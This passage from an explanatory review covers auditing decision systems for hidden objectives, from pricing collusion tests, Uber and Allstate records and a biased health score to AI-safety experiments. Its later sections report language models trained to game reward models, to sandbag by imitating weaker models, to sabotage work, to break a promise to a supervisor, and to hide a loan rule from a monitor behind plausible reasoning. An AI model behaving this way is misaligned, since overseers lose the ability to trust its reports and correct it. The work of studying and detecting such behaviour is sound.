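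The test has to consider each price separately because a simpler version, which compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price, can miss collusion. Suppose a seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more, so the seller passes the simpler test. But it would earn more by keeping the 0.30 and replacing 0.66 with 0.60, so it has positive calibrated regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that the simpler test can also fail when no seller has private information. One seller can steer a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into high prices that benefit both sellers, and both would pass the simpler test.

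High regret is weaker evidence of collusion than low regret is of its absence, because a seller with a poor algorithm can have high regret without colluding. The 2025 paper argues that this matters little, since good algorithms are readily available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. That may justify a rule against high regret, but an auditor still can't tell whether the seller had an undisclosed objective or was just incompetent. A seller might also keep its price at 0.60 because it expects its rival to match any cut, in which case it is still maximising its own profit, but over a longer period. Hartline and colleagues count this as collusion, so they test whether a seller sets the best price against its rivals' current prices, not whether it maximises long-run profit.

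*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 review, recommends legally requiring low calibrated regret, which it calls "swap regret". Recent laws in California and New York instead try to limit the exchange of information between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) object in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that the two approaches can conflict. They prove that in some games, a broad class of algorithms cannot achieve low calibrated regret without creating information that a player can profit from. A regulator therefore could not safely demand both, although the proof uses specially constructed games and doesn't show that the conflict arises in every market.

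### Why the log needs price probabilities

An ordinary sales log records what happened at the price the seller charged, but regret depends on what would have happened at other prices. Many pricing algorithms choose prices partly at random, which makes it possible to estimate sales at those other prices if the seller records the probability of each price in every round.

Suppose a seller has 1,000 busy rounds and 1,000 quiet ones. It charges 0.50 in 1% of the busy rounds and 10% of the quiet ones, and at that price it would sell to 60% of buyers when busy and 20% when quiet. The log might then contain 6 sales in 10 busy rounds and 20 sales in 100 quiet ones, an overall rate of 24%. If the seller had always charged 0.50, it would have sold to 40% of buyers. The overall rate in the log is too low because the seller mostly charged 0.50 when demand was weak.

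The 2024 test corrects this by dividing each sale by the probability that the seller would set that price in that round. A busy-round sale at 0.50 counts as 100 sales and a quiet-round sale as 10, which gives 600 + 200 = 800 sales in 2,000 rounds, or 40%. The auditor doesn't need to know which rounds were busy, but does need to know that the seller drew its prices with the recorded probabilities. Hartline and colleagues say the seller could prove this using cryptography.

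The original test required the seller to give every possible price some chance in every round. A seller might reasonably refuse, for instance if it always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement but puts the burden of proof on the seller by assuming the worst about prices it never tries. It assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try, or to every buyer if it tried no lower price. A seller that only ever charged 0.60 would be treated as if it could have sold to everyone at 0.55. With a cost of 0.1, that would earn 0.45 per round, so the seller would fail even if 0.60 were its best price.

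If the log contains only prices and sales, the auditor can sometimes estimate the probabilities from how often each price appears within a short period. Hartline and colleagues show that this works if the algorithm changes its probabilities slowly. They leave open how to check that from the data, so an auditor who has only the records would have to assume it.

### Unknown costs

The regulator may not know the seller's cost either. The test then considers every cost in a plausible range and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. This protects efficient algorithms from a regulator's bad guess, but it can also let collusion go undetected. In the table, 0.60 is the wrong price if the seller's cost is 0.1 but the best price if it is 0.3. By the same arithmetic, any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31 would make the regret zero, and a cost of 0.15 would halve it.

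The 2025 paper shows that this can happen with a real learning algorithm. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each price from experience. In 100 simulations of a million rounds each, they usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. These estimates also reflect statistical error and the sellers' experiments with other prices. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the true cost would flag the first seller, but one who thought the cost might be 0.3 would clear it.

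The algorithm had the correct cost throughout, so the seller could pass without anyone lying. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. They also suggest requiring third-party pricing software to log the cost each seller enters. Logging would help in this case, but a seller could still enter a false cost.

### How many rounds the test needs

The 2025 paper guarantees that a seller with regret of at most r passes, and one with regret of at least 2r fails, each with probability at least 1 − α, if the number of rounds is at least

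2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p_max / r)² × (1/π_min + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, and π_min is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price it uses. The regret in this guarantee is calculated under the worst-case assumption about untried prices. The seller fails only if its regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost.

Suppose there are five prices, the highest is 1, the seller gives each at least a 2% chance of being chosen, r is 0.01 and α is 5%. The formula gives about nine billion rounds. Halving r would quadruple that. The seller could reduce the number by experimenting more, but experiments also create regret. Choosing at random among the five prices in 10% of rounds would guarantee each one its 2%, but could create more regret than the 0.01 allowed.

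The formula gives a number of rounds that is certain to be enough, but a better analysis might show that far fewer would do. Hartline and colleagues describe the requirement as large and recommend the test mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. For now, the formal test is impractical for most sellers. It adds a safety margin to the estimated regret, and with the million rounds in the Q-learning simulation, that margin would exceed any profit a seller could make, so every seller would fail, including honest ones. The comparison with 0.006 leaves the margin out.

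### Records that would make an objective testable

Both methods test whether the record is consistent with a declared objective, such as valuing all households equally or charging the most profitable price against current rivals. They do not discover an objective from scratch. The implied-weights method also needs the benefit to each person, and the pricing test needs the probability of each price and a good estimate of the seller's cost, none of which ordinary logs contain.

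The example lender could make its own objective testable by recording, for each application, the model's estimate of p, the gain and loss it assumed, and the probability of approval. It would also have to approve a small random share, say 1%, of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose 85% of one group of Eastside borrowers approved this way repay. If the model had put their p at 0.75, it underestimated their repayment rate. If it had put their p at 0.85 and assumed a loss of 4, their expected profit was positive, so neither underestimated repayment nor a larger assumed loss can explain why the lender would normally have refused them. A recorded loss of 9 would explain it, and the auditor could check that figure against the lender's actual losses on Eastside defaults.

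A lender that wanted to hide the penalty could build it into the recorded estimates instead. Lowering every Eastside p by 0.1 would lead to the same decisions and look like an honest mistake in the log. The random approvals would still expose the error. An honest lender would then have a financial reason to correct it, so the auditor could learn more by checking whether later estimates improved.

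## Deployed systems studied from collected records

Researchers who study deployed systems usually have less complete records. They have obtained records from workers, a regulator's files, a hospital and a county government. Unlike the Instacart investigators, they could not choose the cases. How much they could infer about the objective depended largely on whether the records included something to compare with the decisions, such as the operator's own estimate of risk.

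### Uber's fares and pay

Until 2023 Uber kept a fixed share of each British fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it doesn't disclose. The app doesn't show drivers the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

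Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, helped Uber drivers use their legal right to a copy of their own data. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed the files of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. The files had no trip identifier, so they matched payments to trips by timestamp. For a year from February 2022, the fare field no longer showed what the passenger had paid, which left a gap in the data on Uber's share of fares just before dynamic pricing was introduced.

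| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the years before and after the change. The surplus is what passengers paid minus what the driver received. The surplus figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

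Hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included but only by 3% without it, so most of the fall came from longer waits. Waiting time depends on how many drivers are working and how many people want rides, as well as on Uber's algorithm.

Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the share now varied widely from trip to trip. Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Fares also rose. According to Particle News' *Study Finds Uber Dynamic Pricing Cuts Drivers' Pay Despite Higher Fares*, a news aggregator's summary, passengers paid £32.82 per driver hour before the change and £43.50 after it. If those figures are right, Uber's share of total fares rose only from about 26% to 27%, and higher fares account for most of the 38% increase in its surplus. Part of that increase may be inflation, since Binns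 and colleagues mention no adjustment for it.

These results suggest that the algorithm widens the gap between what a passenger will pay and what a driver will accept. Uber's chief executive somewhat supported this reading when he told investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour. Binns and colleagues also found that Uber kept a larger share of higher fares, and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

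That last pattern is weaker evidence of a deliberate policy than it seems, because it would appear even if fares and pay varied at random. Suppose the fare is £1.00 or £1.40 a minute and the driver's pay is £0.70 or £0.90, with all four combinations equally common. Uber keeps 10% or 30% of the lower fare and 36% or 50% of the higher one. It keeps half when the higher fare coincides with the lower pay. The pattern shows that Uber had stopped tying drivers' pay to fares, but not what it was optimising.

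An algorithm that maximised the number of completed rides could also produce these records. It would charge more where passengers were plentiful and pay more where drivers were scarce, sometimes at a loss. To tell the two objectives apart, an auditor could check whether Uber offers drivers different pay for the same trip at the same moment, depending on how readily they have accepted trips before. The study provides only a hint: drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted slightly more of the trips offered to them, which is not what one would expect if Uber paid willing drivers less. But accepting more trips also reduces waiting, which could keep hourly pay up even if Uber paid these drivers less per trip.

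Binns and colleagues also tried to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip. When trained and tested on trips from the same year, their model explained 86% of the variation in 2022 and 2023 and 89% in 2024. That limits how much pay could have been tailored to individual drivers, although trip length alone probably explains much of the variation. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, which the researchers take as a sign that drivers' past experience may no longer help them. But a model trained on 2019 trips explained 83% of the variation in 2024, so the old patterns had not disappeared.

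The volunteers were a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change, but even this comparison of the same people over time could be biased, because drivers whose pay had fallen may have been keener to volunteer. Selection can't account for the trips on which Uber kept half the fare, though it could make them look more common than they are.

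The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse*, attributes the higher fares and lower earnings to dynamic pricing. The study's design can't establish this, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. An Uber spokesperson replied, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. The spokesperson added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, but that total doesn't show hourly earnings.

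### FairFare in Colorado

In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) collected similar records in the US. A Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, who let a payroll-data service download their Uber histories. The resulting dataset covers 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024, and Uber's average share was 30%.

FairFare leaves out rides on which Uber lost money, which may explain part of the difference from the British average of 25%. If Uber kept 30% of the fare on nine of ten rides and lost 20% on the tenth, its average share would be 25% with the tenth ride and 30% without it.

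The share also changed differently over time. In Colorado, it peaked at about 44% in 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024, although Calacci and colleagues believe Uber brought algorithmic pay to many US markets in early 2022. In Britain, the median share rose after a similar change. The Colorado data cover only 45 drivers, so changes in who was driving could explain some of the trend there, but the contrast is still a reason not to infer one fixed objective from either country's records.

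Calacci and colleagues base their conclusion that Uber takes a larger share of airport fares on the most common share, which was higher on those rides. The average share was slightly lower, at 29%. On rides with surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, the most common share was 39%, compared with 27% on other rides. The average on surge-priced rides was only 31%.

Union organisers used the data while negotiating a Colorado law that took effect in February 2025. The law requires ride companies to disclose what the passenger paid and what the driver received.

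### Allstate's proposed prices

The Uber records don't show what each fare would have been under a different objective. A Maryland insurance filing came closer to providing that comparison. In 2013 Allstate, a large US insurer, asked the state to approve new car insurance prices, which insurers are supposed to base mainly on the risk of a claim. When regulators asked for more detail, Allstate supplied three prices for each of 92,792 policies: what the customer was paying, what a new risk model indicated, and what Allstate proposed to charge.

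The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate's Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020), part of an investigation with Consumer Reports, compares customers' current, risk-based and proposed prices. Allstate said it aimed to move customers gradually towards the risk-based prices without increases sharp enough to drive them away. But in a regression, an extra dollar in the current price was associated with 94 cents more in the proposed price, while an extra dollar in the risk-based price was associated with only 12 cents more. The cases the regression predicted badly included a separate group with much larger increases.

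| Proposed change | Policies | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease or none | 48,700 | The risk model indicated a median cut of $150.04, and Allstate proposed $1.92 |
| Small increase | 42,191 | The risk model indicated a median rise of 21.8%, and Allstate proposed at most about 5% |
| Large increase | 1,831 | Allstate proposed rises of 9.5% to 20% |

Everyone in the last group was already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median. The reporters then fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions. It put 99.7% of the policies held back for testing in the right group. Two 32-year-old men were paying $2,617 and $814, and the risk model indicated a rise of about 22% for each. Allstate proposed 20% for the man paying more and 4.8% for the other.

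The filing describes "retention models" that use the current price, among other inputs, to predict whether a customer will stay after a price change. Someone who keeps paying a high price may be less likely to shop around. Together, the prices and the documents suggest that Allstate was considering how high a price customers would tolerate as well as how risky they were to insure.

A wish to protect customers from sudden increases explains part of the pattern, but not why Allstate would protect customers with cheaper policies more. It also doesn't explain the tiny discounts, since a lower price gives nobody a reason to leave. Allstate also didn't need to withhold discounts to keep its revenue from falling. By The Markup's figures, the proposed discounts came to about $120,000 over six months, and the large increases alone to at least $325,000.

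The man facing the 20% rise would still have paid slightly less than his risk-based price, so Allstate may have been lenient with the other man rather than trying to extract more from this one. The withheld discounts are better evidence of overcharging, but the prices can't show whether the retention models produced the different limits or someone at Allstate set them by hand.

Allstate raised no specific objection to the analysis. It said its plans complied with state law, and called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the Maryland plan never took effect. Maryland had rejected the plan as discriminatory in 2014. This does limit the evidence, which shows only the prices Allstate proposed. The Markup's *Suckers List* (2020) identifies ten other states where Allstate's plans mentioned retention models, but those filings lacked the customer-level prices needed to repeat the analysis.

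Drivers in Texas later sued, as The Markup's *What Is Suckers List and Why Texas Drivers Sued Its Creator* reports. An older California case had gone to the state's insurance commissioner in 2016. The parties agreed to mediation in January 2022, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

### A health-care score that predicted cost

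If the records don't include the operator's own benchmark, an auditor may be able to compare a score with what happened later. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) did this for a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse) identifies the score's maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. The researchers had scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

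The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Yet Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The score therefore predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but it understated Black patients' illness. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, mistrust and discrimination as possible reasons.

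The extra care could itself have improved the health of high-scoring patients, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

An auditor with only the scores and patients' health and cost outcomes could have suspected that the model predicted cost, but a closely related target, such as the number of claims, might have fitted the scores equally well. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't have to guess because, unlike most outsiders, they could see the model's inputs and its training target, which was total medical spending.

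To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

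All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy might not have noticed which target a model used. The racial make-up of the top group differed much more between models than accuracy did.

None of this shows that anyone hid an objective. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and the programmes were partly intended to save money. Optum called the study's conclusions misleading, saying that the score was only one of many factors and that the doctor's judgement mattered most. The hospital's records give this reply little support. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given a share of 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

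The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Comparing a score with a model of the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues knew which outcomes to compare. An auditor without such a lead needs a way to search all the recorded inputs for signs of a different objective. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, propose one that needs no queries, only a file of scores, later outcomes and at least some of the inputs:

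1. Check that the scores rise in line with the log odds of the outcome, and rescale them if they don't.
2. Train a "mimic" model to predict the score from the recorded inputs.
3. Train an "outcome" model of the same type, on the same cases, to predict what actually happened.
4. For each input, subtract its contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the mimic model, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

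Both models add up separate contributions:

prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of inputs.

The auditor can plot each h as a curve. If being under 25 adds 0.5 in the mimic model and 0.2 in the outcome model, the score overstates risk for people under 25 by 0.3 compared with the outcomes.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were at least partly public. One was a formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, based on three facts with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave the other inputs zero weight. Chicago police had released a score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, along with 16 inputs, and said that the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

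They then applied the method to COMPAS, using the file ProPublica obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effects of prior offences and of age between 20 and 70. Where they differed, COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds lower scores than their reoffending justified. It also rated Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky than the outcomes suggested, and overstated women's risk relative to men's.

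These differences show where COMPAS departs from an accurate prediction of recorded reoffending, but not why. Only 3% of the people in the file were aged 18 to 20, and only 19% were women, so either model could be unreliable for these groups. COMPAS may also have a simpler form than the outcome model. The recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination against Black people, which would make them a poor standard for judging the score.

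Tan and colleagues found a discrepancy at Lending Club, an online lender, that may have a similarly innocent explanation. In 2007 and 2008, having a mortgage raised the risk of default by more than the lender's scores allowed for, perhaps because the lender was slow to update its model during the housing crisis.

The COMPAS differences may also arise because the file lacks inputs the score used. Tan and colleagues tested for this by measuring the correlation between the errors of the mimic and outcome models. If, for example, COMPAS used a defendant's housing situation, which also predicts reoffending, and the file left it out, both models would tend to be wrong about the same people. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

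Other evidence suggests that the COMPAS file is incomplete. None of the mimic models, including more complex ones, could predict the score to within about two points on its ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people barely improved the predictions, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem. The disagreement over race could therefore come from an unrecorded input that is more common among Black defendants and that COMPAS weights too heavily.

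The test detects a missing input only if the input both affects the score and predicts the outcome. An input used for a hidden penalty may affect the score without predicting the outcome. Suppose the example lender's log included scores but not addresses, and Eastside residents repaid as reliably as similar people elsewhere. The penalty would make the mimic model wrong about Eastside applicants, but the outcome model would be as accurate for them as for anyone else. The two models' errors would be uncorrelated, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the log contained every important input.

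## Experiments in which the hidden objective was planted

Tan and colleagues could check their method on the Chicago police score because the police had said which inputs it used. Nobody outside Uber or Allstate can check a conclusion about those companies in the same way. Some AI researchers avoid this problem by training a hidden objective into a model themselves and asking auditors who don't know the answer to find it. They can then count how often the auditors succeed and, if some of the models have no hidden objective, how often the auditors wrongly report one.

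Most of these experiments use large language models, which are far more complicated than a lending model, so their success rates don't carry over directly to lending. The experiments are more useful for showing how much each kind of access helps.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had four teams investigate a language model with a planted objective. The objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training in place of human raters.

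Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* how Marks and colleagues planted the objective, and they repeat the procedure with another model. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or quote a country's population. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. In the replication, the model also exploited five biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned an objective and not just a list of habits.

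*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one limited to querying the model.

Even that team had an advantage over an auditor who has only records, because it could choose its questions and follow up on odd answers. Someone reading a log of ordinary conversations might have noticed the film recommendations and the population figures. But they would not have learned from the log that reward models favour both, and without that fact the two habits look unrelated.

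The original model did reveal information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when Marks and colleagues had it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method worked on the replication once its creators had trained it to resist questioning. Both methods also require a model that can describe its own objective, and a lending model that outputs only approvals and refusals can't do that.

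AI agents have since replayed the game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on a search of the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity, neither of which a records-only auditor has. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

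### Detection rates in AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. With only a chat interface, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many text fragments for the examined model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. None of the tools for looking inside the model did as well.

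The investigator could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. Every model also had a hidden objective, so these rates don't measure how often the investigator would falsely accuse a model without one.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Someone auditing a company's model wouldn't know which group it resembled.

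One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The chat-only investigator rarely found this behaviour, presumably because it had no reason to pose as one of those researchers. A log of real conversations could be more useful if it recorded where each user worked, since the researchers would already have triggered the behaviour.

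A newer technique requires permission to retrain the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that the technique worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their planted behaviour, so the technique may work less well on subtler cases.

### Games with innocent models

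In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test. The other three did not sandbag and were included to see whether auditors would wrongly accuse them. These three could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three that had no planted objective and missing one of the two that did. After another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

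Taylor and colleagues attribute the first result to relying too much on transcripts and prompting, where the innocent models' odd habits looked suspicious. The guilty models were hard to spot because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their deliberate failures looked like genuine ones. An Eastside penalty would be disguised in a similar way if the lender hid it in its repayment estimates.

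Auditors did much better in an experiment where the sabotaging models had no training in concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that were not trained to sabotage. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human researcher then studied its reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

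The AI auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages obscured it because the innocent models also misbehaved in minor ways. An auditor with a large decision log could miss similar evidence by looking only at averages.

The human in this game worked from records of tests designed to provoke sabotage, and in some of them the model had written down its intention. An auditor with only a lending log would have neither advantage. The game also included only two innocent models, which is too few to measure the rate of false accusations. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

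### Reconstructing a program from its behaviour

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an observer can learn from records and how much experiments add. The researchers hid 75 programs that play five games, including poker and a snake game. A language model received records of each program's play and had to write a program that would make the same moves.

The task had five rounds, each with records of play against 20 opponents. In the version with experiments, the language model could also write up to five opponents per round, for example to force the hidden program into a revealing position. The model could not set up such a position directly.

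The score is the average distance between the two programs' moves in new matches, from 0 for identical moves to 1. Near misses count for something: betting 90 chips instead of 100 is much closer than folding. With experiments allowed, the twelve language models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the hidden one. GPT-5 did best. Four of them also did the task without experiments:

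| Language model | Average distance, records only | Average distance, with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Choosing among existing programs at random, without learning from the records, gave a distance of 0.35, so most of the improvement came from the records. Experiments clearly helped only DeepSeek v4 Pro, and differences of 0.01 mean little because each model attempted each program once. The weaker models often wasted their experiments, for instance on opponents that did nothing. Longer reasoning also reduced GPT-5.5's distance from 0.12 to 0.08, so newer models may recover more.

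This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to reconstruct a decision rule, but the records were unusually good. They included the situation behind each move, and the many opponents made them varied. The hidden programs also never changed or disguised their strategy. A lending log, by contrast, may omit inputs, and the lender may retrain its model during the period the log covers.

Even a perfect copy of a lender's model would reveal its rule but not its objective. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that even the program may not be identifiable, because different programs can behave almost identically.

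### Making two objectives disagree

During training, an automated grader scores a coding model's work. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help users. Lenders A and B were indistinguishable for the same reason until a cap on late fees made their decisions differ. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create such a disagreement by changing what the model believes:

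1. Train one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the alternative.
2. Train a second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use each style. A model that aims to please the grader will follow the grader's preference in both cases.

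The documents must describe both parties' preferences. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preferences, and the models inferred that the other party wanted the same thing. The results then looked alike whichever party a model was trying to please.

On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified every time which party a model was meant to please. It was tested on three models, whose planted objectives were to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The grader-pleasing model, for example, used one style 81 percentage points more often when the documents said that the grader preferred it and users didn't than when they said the reverse.

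But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader when the user and the grader conflicted. Højmark and colleagues think they had planted the objective too weakly, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. They knew there was a problem only because they had planted the objective themselves.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

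| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: preferences swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Ordinary records would therefore have shown the broken promises, but not that the model would mostly keep its promise if it believed the grader wanted honesty.

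This method requires training access because each comparison uses two retrained copies of the model. The tests of coding style alone used 36 copies for each saved version of o3. An auditor who has only decision records must wait for a change outside the model, such as the cap on late fees, to make the suspected objectives favor different decisions.

### A hidden rule in a loan model

*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) planted an objective in a language model that approves loans. Each applicant wants a new loan to pay off an old one. The model is supposed to judge the applicant's finances, but it approves only if its own bank already holds the old loan. To find out who holds it, the model has to use the credit report to trace five sales of the old loan between lenders.

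The model followed the hidden rule in all 252 test cases, but its written reasoning cited the applicant's finances to justify the decision 98.4% of the time. A monitoring model given each case's input and full output flagged 1.6% of the cases, compared with 1.2% for a control model with no hidden objective.

The monitor judged one case at a time, and Ashuach and colleagues had made every applicant's finances borderline, so either decision looked reasonable. An auditor with the whole log would have more evidence, because each applicant appeared twice with the same finances but a different loan to pay off, and was approved once and refused once. A regression would show that income, credit score and debts had no effect on the decision, which is strong evidence against the declared objective.

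The regression wouldn't reveal the hidden rule, because no single field shows who holds the old loan now. An auditor could test for the rule only by first suspecting it and then tracing the sales. If the rule predicted 20 decisions out of 20, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, because an unrelated rule that was right half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of doing the same.

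### What an experiment with only a log would need

No published study appears to have planted an objective in a decision system and then given auditors only its log. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a similar test using Pando, a set of models with planted rules for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. An AI agent tries to infer each rule and is scored on how well it predicts new decisions. But the agent also gets results from tools that examine the model, and the planted rules are not objectives.

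In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors looked for planted sabotage in research projects, using logs of file changes and commands. On average they identified 25.2% of the main ways the work had been sabotaged. Their AUROC, the chance that they would rate a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.588, where guessing would give 0.5. They couldn't look for statistical patterns as an auditor of loans can, because a research project doesn't consist of thousands of similar decisions.

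A log-only study could use the lenders from earlier examples, because several of them make the same decisions for different reasons:

| Planted lender | Cut-off for p | Correct verdict | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks only profit | 0.8 everywhere | Innocent | None needed |
| Subtracts 0.5 from each Eastside loan | 0.9 in Eastside | Undisclosed objective | Decisions after retraining on Eastside loans |
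| Loses 9 on an Eastside default | 0.9 in Eastside | Innocent | Losses on defaults |
| Underestimates Eastside repayment by 0.1 | 0.9 in Eastside | Innocent | Decisions after retraining on Eastside loans |
| Secretly profits from late fees, with q = 1 − p | 0.8 everywhere | Undisclosed objective | Decisions after a cap on fees |

Each audit team would receive a log and the lender's declared objective, without knowing how many lenders had an undisclosed one. Some teams would get only the basic log, and others would also get the records in the last column. Another group could query the same models, which would show how much that access adds.

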